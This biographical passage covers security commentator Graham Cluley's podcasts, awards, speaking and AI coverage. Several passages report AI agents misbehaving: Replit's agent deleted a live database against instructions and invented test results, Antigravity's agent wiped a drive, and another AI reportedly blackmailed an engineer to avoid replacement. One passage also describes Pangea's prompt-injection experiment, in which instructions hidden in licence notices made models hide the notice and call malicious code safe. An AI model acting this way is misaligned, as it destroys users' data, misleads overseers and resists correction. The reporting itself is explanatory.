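All the audience figures come from the show. In *Introducing… The AI Fix podcast*, Cluley put the total at "something like 10 million downloads" in mid-2024, after 378 episodes, or about 26,000 per episode. The sponsorship page, which dates from 2024 or later, lists more than 15,000 downloads in an episode's first week. This is compatible with the higher average because people keep downloading old episodes. The page also lists 43.7% of downloads as coming from the United States and 19.9% from the UK. Download counts don't show the number of listeners, since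 one person may download many episodes and never play some of them. The show has not surveyed its audience in detail, but it tells sponsors it is "fair to assume" that most listeners have an interest in protecting businesses.

### What the podcast won

The podcast's prizes come from the European Cybersecurity Blogger Awards, formerly the European Security Blogger Awards. Cluley announced in *And the Best Security Podcast is…* that Smashing Security had won Best Security Podcast in 2018. Hunt also named Cluley and Theriault among the winners in *I just won the European Security Blogger Award Grand Prix Prize*. They won the title again in 2019, as Cluley reported in *Smashing Security named the Best Security Podcast*.

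The later prizes had different names. IT Security Guru (2022) listed the show as winner of "The Entertainer – Most Entertaining Blog". In 2024 it won "Back to Basics", according to Security on Screen's *Industry veterans and new talent recognised at European Cybersecurity Blogger Awards 2024* (2024). The only prize for best podcast that year was for companies, and it went to another show. The evidence for 2023 is the show's own description in Apple Podcasts' *Smashing Security*, which claims it won both best podcast and most entertaining.

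Biographies disagree because some merge these prizes. The home page and the sponsorship page describe the show as best and most entertaining across 2018, 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024, which is wrong for 2024 and doesn't show which prize it won in each of the other years. The SANS profile is more precise, listing best podcast in 2018, 2019 and 2023, and most entertaining in 2022 and 2023. The show was not among the winners that IT Security Guru (2025) listed the following year.

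Some of the awards' sponsors and judges had business ties to the podcast. Eskenzi PR, a public relations agency, organised the 2022 awards with sponsorship from KnowBe4 and Qualys (Paganini, *Thank you!!! SecurityAffairs awarded as Best European Personal Cybersecurity Blog 2022*, 2022). The 2024 judges included the chief executive of Keeper Security and an employee of KnowBe4 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Industry Veterans and New Talent Recognised at European Cybersecurity Blogger Awards 2024*, 2024). KnowBe4, Qualys and Keeper Security have all sponsored Smashing Security at some point. There is no sign that these ties affected the results, but they make the awards weaker evidence of outside approval.

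### Theriault leaves

In episode 428, on 31 July 2025, Theriault announced that she was stepping down as co-host. She joked that she wanted to watch more Netflix, then explained that a difficult year had made her look at how she spent her time. She said cybersecurity had become a "ginormous monster that I barely recognize anymore". She no longer felt comfortable commenting on it, and keeping up took more and more time. She added that it was even harder beside a co-host who "lives and breathes" the subject.

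Cluley and Theriault recorded each show, listened to it again while editing and once more before publishing. Theriault estimated that they spent more than 150 hours a year listening to each other. She left open the possibility of returning as a guest.

Cluley has continued as the only regular presenter, with guests as co-hosts. In episode 490, in October 2026, the journalist James Ball talked about weak security keys, one of which relied on the number four, and Cluley discussed an alleged hack of Jared Kushner's iPhone. Ball also apologised to video viewers for his streaming eyes, so the show had returned to video, which it dropped in its early days. Cluley published episode 495 on 3 December 2026, bringing the total to 67 episodes in the 70 weeks after Theriault's last.

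### Keynote speaker first

Older biographies call Cluley a "security blogger, researcher and public speaker", in that order. In 2026 the heading on every page of his site reads "Cybersecurity keynote speaker". The menu lists speaking before writing and the podcast, and the home page advertises his talks, with testimonials and a booking form.

He says he has given more than 300 talks on six continents. Many were at security conferences and vendors' events, but he has also spoken to pension managers, Slovenian insurers and NHS staff in Scotland, and at a holiday company's safety conference. In 2019 and 2023 he spoke about passwords and "30 years of cybercrime in 30 minutes". In his keynote at Infosecurity Europe in June 2026, he asked, "If your AI could blackmail your company, would it?"

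Speakers' agencies also promote him with the saying "the cloud is just someone else's computer". "The cloud" means storing data and running programs on a provider's machines over the internet. AAE calls Cluley the originator of the saying, and SANS says he has been recognised as such.

In December 2013, Cluley published *Don't call it 'the cloud'. Call it 'someone else's computer'*, a post quoting an interview he had given to the trade magazine Computing. In the interview, he suggested replacing every "cloud" with "somebody else's computer" so that organisations would think about who could read their data, especially if they had not encrypted it. He was not telling them to avoid cloud services.

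But the linguist Will Styler had published the same idea two years earlier, in *"In the cloud", or on somebody else's computer?* (Styler, 2011). He enjoyed making the substitution whenever he heard "in the cloud". "My data is safe" sounded much less reassuring when the speaker added that it was all on somebody else's computer. Styler also made Cluley's point that the plainer words would make people think before uploading something private.

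Cluley may well have come up with the joke independently, and someone else may have made it before Styler. Neither of them wrote the best-known wording, "There is no cloud, just other people's computers". In *Stop calling it 'the cloud', start selling t-shirts…*, Cluley credited it to Security Memetics and noted that many of the T-shirts and stickers used a design by Chris Watterston. He claimed only to have said something that "became a minor meme", and complained that he had not made a cent from it. Speakers Corner credits him with popularising the phrase, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

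## Co-hosting The AI Fix, 2024 to January 2026

In 2024 Cluley started a second podcast, The AI Fix, a comedy show about artificial intelligence. He and Mark Stockley hosted it for 85 numbered episodes. They talked mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but also regularly discussed robots, especially robot dogs.

### A second show and a new partner

When he announced the podcast on his site, Cluley said he was starting it because a lot had changed since he launched Smashing Security in 2016 and AI was the biggest technology revolution since the internet.

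In his announcement of *The AI Fix*, Cluley wrote that he had launched the show "this week", which has caused some confusion about when it began. The feed for the podcast, which he co-hosted with Stockley, dates the first episode to 15 April 2024, and Cluley also placed it in April in *The AI Fix #31*. The announcement came more than two months later. In it, he mentioned an episode of *Smashing Security* that covered Julian Assange's return to Australia on 26 June, and counted four episodes of the new show. The fifth appeared on 2 July.

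Both dates make sense if the first episode was a trial. It lasted less than 14 minutes, and the next two followed at irregular intervals, on 20 May and 4 June. Weekly publication began with episode 4 on 25 June, and Cluley advertised the show within days.

Stockley is the "cybersecurity evangelist" at ThreatDown, the part of the antivirus company Malwarebytes that sells to businesses. SANS's *Mark Stockley* describes him as a speaker, writer and podcaster who makes complicated security ideas easy to understand, much as Cluley did for Sophos. Cluley said on the show that Stockley had also done "a fair bit of coding". Neither the SANS profile nor the launch post mentions any earlier work together at Sophos or on Naked Security.

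### "AI doesn't exist"

In the first episode, Cluley tried to convince Stockley that AI does not exist. The summary in Cluley's *The AI Fix #1* does not give away the theory, but lists what went into it: a bad hotel room in San Francisco, some "Wizard of Oz style sleight of hand by Amazon", and ChatGPT's refusal to supply offensive terms for the singer Gary Barlow.

In *The Wizard of Oz*, the terrifying wizard turns out to be an ordinary man working machinery behind a curtain. The most important example was Amazon's shops, where customers could pick up goods and leave without going to a till because cameras and sensors worked out what to charge them. The episode's links included two articles promoting this technology and two about its problems, one of which reported that the "AI-powered" shops used a lot of humans.

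Cluley's theory is wrong if taken literally. The hidden workers at Amazon show that one product depended on people, not that every AI system does. ChatGPT's refusal shows only that its makers had restricted what it would produce. But it is sensible to ask who is doing the work when a company advertises AI, and Cluley kept returning to the question. In December 2024 he described how Google had unskilled people guessing whether its Gemini chatbot's answers were right. In April 2025 he found a supposed AI that was actually a warehouse full of people.

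The hosts liked the first episode enough to repeat it on New Year's Eve 2024. Cluley did not stick to the view in its title, though. In Smashing Security's *How hackers turned AI into their new henchman* (2025), he told Stockley that AI systems were "pretty damn good" at finding bugs in code. He had used them to work out what some of his own old programs did and to suggest improvements, and found the results "very impressive".

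### Who brought which story

Episodes typically lasted 35 to 50 minutes. The hosts joked about several short news items, then each told the other a longer story.

In a July 2025 clip, Stockley asked Cluley to imagine a shop, and Cluley described a newsagent's with sweets, newspapers and cleaning products. Stockley asked him to make it smaller, then smaller again, and then showed him a photograph of a minibar with an iPad on top. The clip appears in Smashing Security's *Replit panics, and the AI that will kill you* (2025), a compilation that Cluley released the week after Theriault left that podcast.

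Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had let Claude run this shop for its staff for a month. Claude started with $1,000, chose the stock and set the prices. It turned down $100 for a $15 pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were its only customers. It lost $200 in a day after one of them jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others began ordering metal objects too. It once promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The joke about the shrinking shop gave listeners a fair idea of the experiment's scale before they heard the results.

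Cluley tended to bring stories about something going wrong, and Stockley to explain research. They kept to this division only loosely, as shown by the episode notes published by Cluley and Stockley and later by The AI Fix.

| Episode | Cluley's story | Stockley's story |
|---|---|---|
| 37, 11 February 2025 | A maze that traps AI programs collecting material from websites | Poor security at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek |
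| 40, 4 March 2025 | A woman whose life was saved after ChatGPT sent her to hospital | How a little negativity made the model GPT-4o behave badly |
| 50, 13 May 2025 | Oxford researchers who made a "digital twin" of a grandmother | A dead man's AI likeness at his killer's trial |
| 55, 17 June 2025 | ChatGPT's defeat by a 1979 Atari chess game | Apple's research questioning whether AI models really reason |
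| 80, 9 December 2025 | A Google programming tool that erased a user's drive | Research suggesting that chatbots do better when users are rude |
| 83, 13 January 2026 | Chatbots that explained a made-up idiom | Research on new ways to corrupt language models |

The usual division is clear in June, December and January. In February, however, Stockley told the story of the security failure. Cluley's March story was about an AI success, and in May he covered the research while Stockley covered the court news. The division also doesn't fit stories about research projects that go wrong, as Anthropic's shop did.

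### What the security background added

Episode 80 covered Antigravity, a tool that uses an AI agent, which is a program that can carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. A user reported that the agent had wiped an entire drive when it was supposed to clear a cache of temporary files. Cluley used the case to ask what happens when people give such agents real power.

He had told a similar story that summer about Replit, a service that writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. Jason Lemkin, who is well known in the business software industry, had been building a product with Replit's agent for about nine days when he asked it to clean up the code. The agent found a database that nobody had used for two weeks and deleted it, along with the code that referred to it. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin had told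 the agent not to change anything without permission. He later found that it had also invented test results, reporting a success rate of 88% when the real rate was 48%.

Cluley introduced this with a mistake from his antivirus days. His boss had lent him the code for the virus-finding engine to see whether he could speed it up. After an evening's work, Cluley announced that it was 20% faster. He had not noticed that it no longer detected any viruses, because he had none at home to test it on.

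Much of the comedy came from treating Replit's agent as a guilty programmer. When Lemkin demanded an explanation, it replied that it had "panicked", and Cluley described its answers as lies and a cover-up. These answers are poor evidence of why the agent deleted the database, since a language model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it is true. Cluley's advice, which does not depend on the confession, was that listeners should keep AI programmers "well away from live systems" until they were sure the code was safe, and should not let an agent decide what went into use.

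Some of his other stories were about people deliberately fooling AI systems. In September 2025, with Stockley as his guest on Smashing Security, Cluley described an experiment by Pangea, an AI security company. Its researchers put instructions inside the legal notices that programmers often include with their code. After an ordinary copyright warning, they told the AI not to mention the notice and to report that the code was harmless. Most of the 12 leading models Pangea tested were vulnerable. One of Google's tools recommended running code that would have given an attacker remote access to the user's computer.

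Cluley compared this to an antivirus program clearing a virus because it contains the message "I'm not a virus". A signature scanner cannot be fooled this way because it does not follow instructions in the files it checks. A language model receives both the user's request and the code as text, so it can mistake part of the code for a request. Cluley named three models that had resisted well, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Stockley was "underwhelmed" that any of them had needed to resist. Cluley still advised against relying on an AI's assessment that code was safe.

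The podcast's security coverage also overlapped with Cluley's paid writing. In *The AI Fix #74*, on 28 October 2025, he asked whether anyone should trust passwords or credit card details to an AI browser, a web browser with a built-in agent. Six weeks later, he wrote an article for Fortra about advice that businesses should block these browsers.

Episode 83 covered a test of chatbots that needed no technical skill. A journalist invented a saying and asked several chatbots what it meant, and only one recognised that it was made up. The saying had no established meaning, so any chatbot that confidently explained it was inventing the explanation. This is a neat way to catch chatbots making things up, although a single phrase cannot show how often they invent answers to ordinary questions. Cluley told Stockley that he had started lying to chatbots himself.

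The show's headlines are a poor guide to Cluley's views. The notes for episode 4 gave AI a 99.9% chance of wiping out humanity within 100 years, and nine weeks later the notes for episode 13 described AI as no existential threat. Both claims came from other people's research and were used for jokes. His advice about live systems and unsafe code is much better evidence, because he gave reasons for it and repeated it in different settings.

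### The newcomer's prize

IT Security Guru reported that The AI Fix won a prize called "The Newcomer" at the European Cybersecurity Blogger Awards on 4 June 2025. The awards covered blogs and video channels as well as podcasts. This appears to be the prize behind the description "Winner of Best New Podcast 2025" in the show's publicity, which is the show's own wording.

A panel of judges and a public vote decided the winners. In *The AI Fix nominated for top podcast award. Vote now!*, Cluley (2025) asked listeners for help because "we're neither a blog nor about cybersecurity". Eskenzi PR again organised the awards, and Keeper Security, whose chief executive was again a judge, sponsored them.

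### The change of presenter

Cluley's last episode of *The AI Fix* was number 85, on 27 January 2026. He talked about robots for pets and their supposed mental health problems, while Stockley explained why the AI researcher Yann LeCun thought the industry was wrong about language models. The episode notes list both men as presenters. On 3 February, Stockley was the only named presenter, with David Ruiz as guest host. Other guests followed, including Corey Noles of the AI newsletter The Neuron, and the show was still publishing episodes in May.

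Neither host appears to have explained the change publicly. The notes for episodes 85 and 86 do not mention it, and the list of episodes on Cluley's site ends at 85, with no farewell post. Theriault, by contrast, had given her reasons on air when she left Smashing Security six months earlier.

By late February, the show's notes included a sponsor link for Anthropic, whose work the hosts had often discussed. The link now also appears under episodes from 2024, but older copies of those notes do not have it, so it does not prove that Anthropic sponsored the show while Cluley was presenting.

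Cluley has continued to discuss AI on Smashing Security, which now advertises stories of "hacking, cybersecurity, and rogue AI". On 12 February 2026 the podcast covered Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents only, where bots seemed to be inventing religions and plotting against humanity. Smashing Security concluded that much of this was people pretending to be bots. Cluley had discussed a similar case nearly two years earlier, when he looked for the humans behind Amazon's shops. He and Carl Miller later considered in *Smashing Security podcast #457* whether governments were poisoning AI models with false information. He and Tanya Janca discussed Anthropic's accidental leak of its programming tool's code in *Smashing Security podcast #463*. They also discussed the company's new model Mythos, which could find software flaws and combine them into attacks.

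Cluley's talks have drawn on the same material. In June 2025, a year before Cluley's Infosecurity Europe keynote on AI blackmail, Stockley told The AI Fix's listeners about an AI that tried to avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer. The biography on Cluley's *About* page mentions Smashing Security but not The AI Fix.
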